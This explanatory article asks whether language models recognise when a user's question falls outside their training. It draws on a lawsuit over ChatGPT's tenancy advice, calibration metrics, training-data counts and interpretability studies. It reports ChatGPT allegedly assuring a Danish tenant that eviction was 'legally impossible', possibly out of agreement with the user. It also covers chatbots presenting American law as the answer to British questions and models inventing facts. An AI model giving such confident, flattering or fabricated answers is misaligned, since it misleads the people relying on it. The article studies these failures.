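# Can language models recognise when a user's situation lies outside their training?

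## What does it mean for a situation to lie outside a model's training?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. A model learns from an enormous body of writing that covers some subjects in detail and others hardly at all. People also ask about subjects that the writing barely covers, such as a tenancy in a small country, a disease with a few hundred patients, or a university's own appeals procedure. Whether a model can recognise that it has seen little relevant material depends on what it knows, on whether its internal computation changes when the material is unfamiliar, and on what it then tells the user. A model may not know a rule and still answer confidently, even if its internal computation reflects the gap.

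Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old tenant in Denmark, sued OpenAI in California in November 2026 over one such answer from ChatGPT, or something close to it. *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction* (Thorsen, 2026) reports his claim that the chatbot repeatedly assured him that Danish tenancy law let him withhold rent without losing his home, and that it drafted the letter telling his landlord so. According to the complaint, as quoted in *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (Tech Times UK, 2026), ChatGPT wrote, "You will not end up on the street. Legally impossible". Elmfelt withheld three months' rent, and the authorities evicted him in June 2026.

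Danish practice seems to be much harsher than that. The landlord sends a written demand that gives the tenant at least 14 days to pay, according to BoligPortal's *What should I do if the tenant hasn't paid the rent?*, a help page from a Danish rental site. If the tenant still doesn't pay, the landlord may terminate the tenancy immediately, according to the legal directory Global Law Experts. In California, by contrast, tenants may withhold rent when a landlord fails to fix defects that threaten health or safety, as the California Department of Real Estate's *Dealing With Problems* explains. The allegations remain unproven, and nothing in the press reports establishes that ChatGPT applied an American rule to Denmark. The Californian rule would not have covered Elmfelt's dispute either, which was about a dog and a disputed debt. He also exchanged more than 41,000 messages with the chatbot,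 and in a conversation that long, a tendency to agree with the user could explain the assurances just as well as a shortage of relevant training text.

*We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, by the British law academics Ryan and Hardie, describes a simpler and better-documented version of the error. They put six questions typical of their free law clinic to four chatbots of the 2023 generation. The first answers often relied on American law, frequently without saying so. For most of the questions, the chatbots gave an answer under English law only after the researchers asked whether any English law covered the problem. So the chatbots had at least some English law to draw on, but the original questions hadn't prompted them to use it. Those systems are old now, but the distinction between missing and unused knowledge matters for everything that follows.

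### Coverage is a matter of degree

In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of real text. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable, and repeats this across trillions of words. Later stages train the model to give useful answers. Training does not give the model a list of what it has read. It learns a rule repeated on thousands of pages much better than one found on three obscure pages, and when it writes about the obscure rule, it may fluently include details from similar, better-known rules. In *AI & tenancy advice*, Ross (2026) warns renters in the Australian state of New South Wales that a chatbot may mix the state's tenancy law with rules from elsewhere and still sound confident.

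Coverage is the amount of training text that bears on a given case. Californian tenancy law presumably has a lot, Danish tenancy law less, and the house rules of one housing association in Aarhus perhaps none. No sharp line separates "inside" from "outside". How far thin coverage leads to wrong answers is an empirical question.

Machine-learning researchers have an older vocabulary for the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the standard assumption as a contract: training examples and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases in the same proportions. Use in the world breaks the contract whenever a model meets new laws or new kinds of user. If P is the training distribution, Q is the distribution of cases in use, and R is the model's average error on each, then

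R(Q) = R(P) + [R(Q) − R(P)].

The equation is true by definition, but it shows where the difficulty is. Tests on material that resembles the training text estimate R(P) but not the term in brackets, so a model can perform perfectly on P while its behaviour on cases that P never contained remains unknown.

Such situations are usually called "out of distribution", but the label is hard to apply strictly to language models because nobody knows exactly what mix of text is in the trillions of words a model was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories with no typing errors, then introducing typos into a chosen share of the words, so the typos were known to be new to the model. A question about Danish tenancy law put to a commercial chatbot can't be classed as new in the same way, since the chatbot's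 training data certainly included some Danish law. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed statistical model of language against which a sentence could be judged abnormal. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how well the training data covered a user's question than whether the question was in or out of distribution.

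### Four conditions that look alike to the user

A person who gets a bad answer sees only the bad answer. Four quite different conditions could lie behind it.

Some rare topics involve unusual words, which give a model at least one warning sign to react to. For example, a question about udal tenure, a form of landholding of Norse origin that survives in Orkney and Shetland, contains a term that appears in few texts. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes this kind of shift for language models as trouble with unfamiliar vocabulary, style or structure.

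Other cases look ordinary, but different rules apply. "My landlord wants the flat back, how much notice do I get?" reads the same whether the tenant lives in Aberdeen or Leeds, but Scotland and England have different renting laws. If a model recognises unfamiliar situations only by odd wording, it will miss this one. Even if the user mentions Aberdeen, the rest of the question still matches a great many from England. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a related theoretical distinction between shifts that a model can detect from the text and shifts in variables that it cannot, and argues that established methods deal only with the observable part. The paper addresses how these hidden variables distort the evaluation and training of models rather than how models answer users, but a tenant's unstated location is also a variable missing from the text.

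Sometimes a user's question is underspecified, meaning that it omits a fact the answer depends on. Ross tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot with a message from an imaginary tenant in New South Wales whose landlord wanted to move back in and had given 41 days' notice by text. The tenant asked when they had to move. The correct notice period is 60 or 90 days, depending on the length of the tenant's current fixed term, which the message did not mention. Gemini pointed out that it needed more information, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave the impression that the period was always 90 days. Ross put one question to each tool once, so the test provides little evidence of how often this failure happens.

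Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric (chance in the world) and epistemic (ignorance that more data would remove). *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that an omitted fact fits neither category strictly, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise separates what the user left out from what the model does not know. The tenant's fixed term is not random, and more training text could not have supplied it. The tenant knows about the fixed term but does not realise that it matters.

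Finally, some questions have no known answer, such as how a tribunal will read a clause that no tribunal has yet considered. Even complete training coverage would not help a model answer these. Research on whether models decline to answer often fails to separate such questions from those that the model's training covered thinly. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) and in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) both class a question as "unanswerable" if the answer is unknown or if it is merely beyond the model's own knowledge. That is reasonable for grading a refusal, but a model could score well on "unanswerable" questions by recognising unsolved problems, even if it could not recognise when a question concerns an unfamiliar country's law.

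### What a model can do about it

A model can respond in six ways. It can answer, answer with a scope statement (a sentence saying which place, group or rules the answer applies to), ask the user, look the matter up, abstain (decline to give a substantive answer because it does not know or lacks information), or refer the user to a person. Which one fits depends on what would close the gap.

| Condition | Would more training text have helped? | Would asking the user help? | Fitting response |
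|---|---|---|---|
| Topic is rare and looks rare | Yes, if such text exists | Seldom | Look it up; failing that, abstain and refer |
| Case looks ordinary, different rules apply | Yes | Only if the place or institution is unclear | Look up the local rule, or answer with a scope statement |
| User omitted a deciding fact | No | Yes | Ask, or give the answer for each possibility |
| Nobody knows | No | No | Explain that the matter is open, and abstain from a verdict |

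A scope statement is different from a general disclaimer. All the chatbots in Ryan and Hardie's study told users that giving legal advice was not their function and recommended a professional, yet the same systems presented American law as the answer to a British question. A warning that comes with every legal answer cannot help users identify the bad ones, whereas a scope statement such as "This is the position in most American states" would have helped them see that the answer was not about British law.

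Asking a clarifying question helps only if the model can use the reply. One of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) incorporates this limit. It instructs a model to answer if it can reliably give exactly one distinct answer, to ask if two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give, and to abstain if it cannot answer reliably on any reading. But if a tenant does not name a country, and the model can reliably state the Californian rule but not the Danish one, it has only one reliable answer. Taken literally, the prompt then instructs it to answer with Californian law. Stating that the answer applies only to California would fix this, but the prompt does not include that option.

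Users could supply the relevant details themselves. Which?, the British consumer organisation, advises people to specify, for instance, whether they want the rules for Scotland or for England and Wales, and not to assume that an AI tool will work it out. This is sensible advice for details like the country, but it helps less with details like the length of a fixed term because, as Ross observes, the user may not know which questions are relevant either.

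Looking things up fills some gaps in a model's training, but a model can find the right page and still misreport the rule. All three tools in Ross's test drew on New South Wales government websites, and all three made mistakes. Sometimes the source is also almost impossible to search. Writing for the Law Society of Scotland in May 2026, Mitchell Skilling describes a rent case in which landlords cited two tribunal decisions supplied by an AI tool. The tribunal's website has no search by reference number, and neither the sheriff nor the tribunal's staff could find the decisions. Skilling found one, a real decision that had nothing to do with the landlords' argument.

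Researchers use "abstention" more loosely than the definition above. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats it as a spectrum from "I don't know" to a cautious answer with a disclaimer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests for this behaviour, counts a clarifying question as abstention and, when a question is ambiguous, also counts an answer for each possible meaning. An abstention rate from such a test may therefore include many useful responses. *PassiveQA* (2026) distinguishes between reasons for declining. Its system tells the user whether its knowledge base lacks the topic altogether or covers it without the needed information, and its fallback message suggests a specialised source.

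### Measuring confidence

To choose among these responses, a model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers get this estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to words or from its stated confidence, such as "I am 85% sure". They separately test whether the estimate matches how often the model is right and whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

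A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into confidence bands and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers in it. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy when the difference is positive, is only 78 − 74 = 4 points, because confidence is too high in one band and too low in the other, and the gaps partly cancel.

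AUROC measures how well a score ranks members of one class above members of another. Here, it is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three right answers have confidence scores of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers have scores of 70 and 50. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Subtracting 30 points from every score changes the calibration greatly but leaves the AUROC the same, because the ranking doesn't change.

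Selective prediction puts the ranking to work: the system answers only when confidence is high and passes on the rest. With the same five answers and a threshold of 75, it answers two and gets both right. With a threshold of 55 it answers four and gets three right. The answered share, the fraction of cases the system takes on, has doubled from 40% to 80%, and accuracy has dropped from 100% to 75%. (Many papers call the answered share "coverage", which has nothing to do with coverage in training text.)

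### Why a good average says little about an unusual user

Suppose 100 tenants consult a chatbot. Ninety have common cases, and the chatbot answers 90% of these correctly. The other ten have unusual cases, and it answers 40% of those correctly. It states 85% confidence in every answer.

The model gets 81 of the 90 common cases and 4 of the 10 unusual ones right, or 85 out of 100. It gives every tenant the same 85% confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 45 points on the unusual cases and underconfident by 5 on the common ones. These errors cancel because there are nine times as many common cases. Tenants with unusual cases make up a tenth of the total but receive six of the fifteen wrong answers.

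Identical scores cannot rank the answers, so AUROC is 0.5, which does indicate a problem. But AUROC would also be 0.5 if the mistakes were spread evenly across all 100 tenants, so it doesn't show who is at risk. Selective prediction doesn't help either, because with identical scores the model must answer everyone or no one. If the model could recognise the ten unusual cases and pass them on, it would answer the other 90 tenants with 90% accuracy, but it would also turn away four people whom it would have advised correctly.

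Overconfidence on unusual cases gets harder to detect as those cases get rarer. If they make up 1% of cases instead of 10%, underconfidence of just half a point on the other 99% cancels out overconfidence of 49.5 points on the unusual ones. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about a point in either direction, so nobody would notice the half-point underconfidence.

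Real models show gaps of this kind between groups. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3, a Meta model from 2024, had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in other languages. A user writing in one of those languages would learn little about the model's calibration from the English figure.

The natural remedy is multicalibration, which requires confidence scores to be calibrated within each group as well as overall. For example, if medical questions are one of the groups, the score must be trustworthy on average across them (*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, 2026). *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that runs in hundreds of Meta's production models. But a score can be trustworthy on average across medical questions and still be unreliable for a rare disease, just as good calibration overall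 can hide errors in a small group. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that such methods typically need someone to specify the groups, or tests that stand in for them, beforehand. A tester who lists "housing law" and "Denmark" may still never think of a Danish tenant with two dogs and a disputed debt. The paper instead tries to map where confidence goes wrong across all possible inputs.

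## Does thin coverage in the training data lead to wrong answers?

To find out whether thin coverage causes errors, a researcher has to establish how much text about a subject a model was trained on, then test how well it answers questions on that subject. Establishing the amount of text is harder than testing the answers.

### Counting what a model has read

Companies that sell chatbots rarely disclose their training text, so most counts come from open corpora. *Dolma* (2024) released a corpus of about three trillion English tokens from web pages, scientific papers, code, books, social media and encyclopedias. It is part of the OLMo project, which publishes language models together with their data. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that counts the exact occurrences of a string of words in corpora of this size, in about thirty milliseconds according to *Detectable Only Where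 It Is Confounded* (2026). It can also count how often two terms occur near each other. *Counting Clues* (2025) counted such pairs in 3.4 billion Dolma documents, but the tool finds them only within 1,000 tokens and gives estimates for very common terms.

Searching for an exact phrase gives only a minimum count, because it misses passages with even small differences, such as a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* found that searching for a 140-word paragraph typically returned no matches. Exact searches also miss paraphrases and translations, so an English phrase finds none of the Danish pages on a Danish rule. Searching for a name can miss relevant passages and also return irrelevant ones. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that many passages call "the team",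 while a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. They labelled the mentions in English Wikipedia, including pronouns, with the person or thing meant. For 66% to 80% of the subjects tested, the index built from these labels found more relevant passages than name searches did. Adding known aliases made the name searches worse, and in one case only 27% of the passages found were relevant.

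The corpus searched may also differ from the model's training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used a Dolma release to study OLMo 2, but describes it as a proxy for the mixture that OLMo 2 trained on. The public index also omits a separate set of texts used at the end of the OLMo 2 models' first stage of training, and later stages added more. For commercial models, researchers often estimate coverage from a subject's popularity, such as its Wikipedia page views. Such errors matter less in a comparison of thousands of questions than in a single user's case, where a count of zero doesn't prove that the model never saw the rule.

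### Fewer documents, more errors

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents instead of phrases. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those in the training data that mention both Dante and Florence. The researchers used software to identify the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text, then asked trivia questions to models trained on that text. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

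Models do worst on questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, and this doesn't seem to be because those questions are harder. People who had the background text in front of them did best on those same questions. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the first model already did badly on those. This is good evidence that the documents themselves made the difference, even though the counting was rough. In a check of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

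In one of their side results, the number of documents about a subject no longer predicted accuracy when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. This matters for unusual users because, by the same logic, a model could train on a lot of text about Denmark and still get a Danish notice period wrong.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, estimated coverage from Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about people, places and works that vary widely in popularity. On the 4,000 least popular, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Models could guess the answers to some obscure questions, for instance by inferring nationality from a name, so a right answer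 doesn't prove that the training text covered the fact.

The two groups disagreed about the effect of model size. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger BLOOM models did steadily better on rare facts, but so slowly that a model would need an impractically large number of parameters to match people. The paper puts that number at 10<sup>18</sup> in its body and 10<sup>15</sup> in its introduction. Both groups found that giving the model a relevant passage to read helped most with rare subjects.

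### What size and reasoning have changed

Models still tend to answer less accurately when fewer training documents cover a fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a small model with fully open training data and found that it was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts recall across languages, from early in training. However, the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained learned some facts from ten passages or fewer and forgot others that had appeared in more than a thousand.

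Much larger models know more obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and based its results on the 1,311 questions left after removing ambiguous ones. Among open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. On the second most obscure tier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the comparison, scored 16.5% without reasoning and 46% with it. Among models of the same size, newer ones showed no statistically significant improvement between September 2023 and June 2026 (0.13 points a month), while scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test that depends more on reasoning, rose by about two points a month.

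The best models scored only 22% to 28% on the most obscure tier, partly because Li filled it with questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed. The scoring also gives zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so it understates how much cautious models know.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that many errors on rare facts come from failures to retrieve something the model has stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted a fact as known only if the model could usually answer all four direct and reversed questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

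The second test is much stricter than the first, which explains some of that difference. Comparing rare and popular facts is more informative because the same tests were used for both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the stored facts, it recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. When the model could reason before answering, these figures rose to about 83% and 96%, which narrowed the gap even though the questions need no deduction.

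In Li's tests, by contrast, reasoning added only about two points on average and nothing on the most obscure tier. The two results are probably compatible. Training corpora tend to include even little-read Wikipedia pages, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of stored facts that the model could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of facts that it had not stored. Reasoning can also introduce errors. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that a model's final answer is more likely to be false if the model invents facts while reasoning.

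Li's results also suggest why a model can answer some questions about a subject correctly but get the detail a user needs wrong. In a small group of 39 questions about the best-known entities in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Results for towns were even worse, because most pages that mention a town are about its weather, sport or transport.

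All of this evidence comes from short factual questions with one correct answer. A tenant's problem may depend on several rules, their exceptions and the date of the last amendment. Kandpal and colleagues left open whether the same relation holds for other kinds of task. Legal details are probably no easier to learn from a few pages than birthplaces are, but we can't infer an error rate for Danish tenancy law from results on trivia questions.

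### A lower bound for facts without a pattern

There is also a theoretical reason to expect errors, even from a model trained on flawless text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends a result that Kalai and Vempala proved for a simpler setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The result covers base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Birthdays are the usual example, because knowing many people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out anyone else's.

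A text might contain ten statements of birthdays, with five giving Einstein's, three giving Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. Alan Turing's estimator for the chance that the next statement concerns someone new is the share of statements about people who appear exactly once, called the singleton rate. Here it is 2 in 10, or 20%. If many people have appeared only once, there are probably many others who haven't appeared yet. A model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, so the unavoidable errors concern the people who never appeared. The model can only guess their birthdays, and it will be right about once in 365 tries.

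The theorem states that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Take every response to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Then δ is the difference between how often the model produces those responses and how often they occur in the training distribution.

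Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, less δ. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. The singleton rate is therefore a good approximate lower bound on the error rate only when N is large. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some method achieves an error rate close to s, so in large samples the bound can't be much higher.

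The assumptions are strong. The correct answers must be random and unrelated to one another, the training text must contain no errors, each fact must have a single wording, and users must ask about the same subjects in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last three fail. The first assumption does not fit law well. Tenancy rules in different countries resemble one another, which can sometimes help a model infer a rule it has never seen and sometimes mislead it.

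Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the idea in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. In very simple word-pair models trained on film facts, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. False statements also increased with the singleton rate in fine-tuned language models. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately increases the mismatch δ, reduced false statements by up to 40% because it made the models more likely to produce facts they had learned well.

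A model that abstains can escape the bound in the same way. Suppose it gives the right date for everyone in its training text and answers "I don't know" for the 20% of questions about people it never saw, so it makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, the model's preferred responses make up all of its output but only 80% of the training distribution, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues call such a model miscalibrated, but only in the sense that its output departs from its training text. Its confidence can still match its accuracy perfectly. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, which is why the bound applies to base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, although Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" discourage it.

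### Failing and knowing that one is likely to fail

The abstaining model in that example has to identify which people are missing from its training text, but a real model has no list or count of its training documents to check.

Someone with outside information about how well a subject is covered can often predict when a model will answer wrongly. Mallen and colleagues built a system that looked up a passage only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold. It improved performance on PopQA by up to 10% and roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often phrases from questions and answers appeared in an open training corpus and used the counts to help detect false answers. In both cases the warning came from external data rather than from the model.

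Without such a database, a model must rely on indirect signs, such as whether a name is familiar, whether several attempts at an answer agree, or how evenly its probabilities are spread over the alternatives. Calderon and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with reasoning. To use it only where it helps, a model must first recognise that its direct recall is inadequate. Relying on familiar names is particularly risky because it would suggest that the model knows the year a famous bridge opened, even if it doesn't.

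## Do models register internally that something is unfamiliar?

A model processes a user's whole message before it produces the first word of its answer, and researchers who can run the model themselves can record what it computes. These records often contain some sign of whether the answer will be correct. The sign is clearest when the question contains an obscure name. It is much weaker when the model makes a mistake about a familiar subject, as it may with a tenant whose question looks like thousands of others.

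### How researchers look inside a model

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from other tokens to the hidden state, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the result and adds its output. After the last layer, the hidden state at the end of the message determines the probabilities for the next token. If unfamiliarity affects the answer, it must do so through the hidden states.

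*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) asked a model each question five times and labelled the question "known" if all five answers were right and "unknown" if all five were wrong. Simple classifiers called probes then predicted the label accurately from the model's hidden state, before the model had produced an answer. The probes' accuracy rose quickly over the early and middle layers, so the model seems to need some computation before the difference appears.

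That labelling leaves out questions that a model gets right only some of the time. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead labelled each question by a single answer. Their probe computes w·x + b, where x is the hidden state and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. A positive result predicts a right answer and a negative result a wrong one, while the distance from zero measures confidence. Known and unknown questions separated cleanly far from zero but overlapped heavily near it. An and colleagues attribute some of the overlap to lucky guesses and badly formatted answers. But training can cover a subject only partly, so many real questions probably fall in this middle region too.

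A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the hidden state partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes. They may delete what one component adds, or "steer" the model by changing the hidden state x to x + αd, where d is a direction and α sets how much of it to add. The directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to a recognisable idea.

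### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They tested Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

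Some features were active almost exclusively on one of the two groups, for all four kinds of name. One responded to altered names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while another responded to the real versions. The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Those songs are closer to a real user's case than the altered names are, because they exist and people might ask about them.

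The researchers found these features in the base model, then strengthened them in the version tuned as a chatbot. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name feature's direction, refusals became much rarer. Chatbot tuning therefore seems to have built on a distinction the base model had already learned.

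Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads fetch facts about a name and carry them to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, so less information about it reached the answer.

The steering additions in this experiment were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The feature also had little influence on what the model reported about itself. With no steering, the 2-billion-parameter model still leaned towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

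A separate feature, in an older Gemma chatbot, helped predict errors on the questions the model did answer, though far from perfectly (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, this feature was most active on statements that something was undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit (a group of connected features) is active by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default and allow an answer. The made-up name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered, quite consistently,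 that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the recognition may still suppress the default, and the model then makes up something plausible. The circuit responds to familiarity with the name, even when the model doesn't know the answer. "Denmark", "landlord" and "rent" are familiar words, so a mechanism like this probably wouldn't stop the model from answering a question about Danish rent law, however little it had learned about the subject. That is an inference, since neither study tested such questions. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and that it takes a person hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words.

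### Why a model may answer anyway

Models often give an answer when they lack one, which is puzzling if they register that they lack it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten open chatbot models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In one collection, the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer. In the other two, they come with passages that lack the text needed to answer them.

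Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues divided the tokens into those that typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know", and all the others. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token).

The margin is positive when the model leans towards answering and negative when it leans towards abstaining. In one example, an unanswerable question had a margin of 3.25. A difference between logits corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so the best answering token was e<sup>3.25</sup>, or about 26, times as probable as the best abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

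The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, so the models carried information about whether a question was answerable. The margin's AUROC averaged 0.811 across the models and collections, and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. However, an average of 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, meaning that the model leaned towards answering when it should have declined. This share ranged from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

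Because every component adds to the hidden state, Nguyen and colleagues could split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. To find the components that mattered, they gave each one a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) and tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning under pressure to turn everything on, and again under pressure to turn everything off. Most dials followed the pressure. The components whose dials did not, typically about 5% of the model, make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The researchers call a component "commitment-promoting" if its dial stayed on despite pressure to turn off, and "abstention-promoting" if its dial stayed off despite pressure to turn on.

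The commitment-promoting components tend to be concentrated in earlier layers than the other kind. Over roughly the first 80% of the layers, contributions pushed the model towards answering, even when it eventually abstained. Their total then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but when it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the late correction was too small to reverse it.

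The early components seem to push models to answer and the later ones seem to push weakly towards abstaining, but the results of removing components only partly fit this account. Removing the abstention-promoting components made models answer more, as expected, with 17.1% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and 7.8% flipping the other way. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more, when it should have made them more cautious. In this case, 31.7% of decisions flipped towards answering and only 3.4% towards abstaining, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.17. The early components evidently do more than push for an answer, since the model relies on them to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The dials sorted components by how they affect that difference, so the name "commitment-promoting" is somewhat misleading.

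Strengthening the late components that hold back answers isn't enough to make a model abstain only when it should. Amplifying them to as much as three times their normal strength cut wrongful answers on the test questions from about 30% to 20%, but it raised wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to about 42%. Even a thousandfold amplification didn't eliminate wrongful answers.

Reading the information separately worked better. The researchers trained a small network to decide whether to answer, based on the contributions of 16 to 64 components from the circuit. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and it reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components was barely better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. However, an existing detector that learns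 from the whole hidden state averaged about 79%, so any good method that learns from labelled examples can achieve most of the improvement. The network still beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two collections it had not seen in training.

The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to questions that have an answer. A question about the notice period in a Danish tenancy has an answer, and the user normally supplies no passage for the model to check. The two collections with missing text are a little closer to the case of a tenant who leaves out the length of a fixed term, but the model can still see what it has to work with. The gap between signal and behaviour also appears in a forum post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, which reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to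 abstain.
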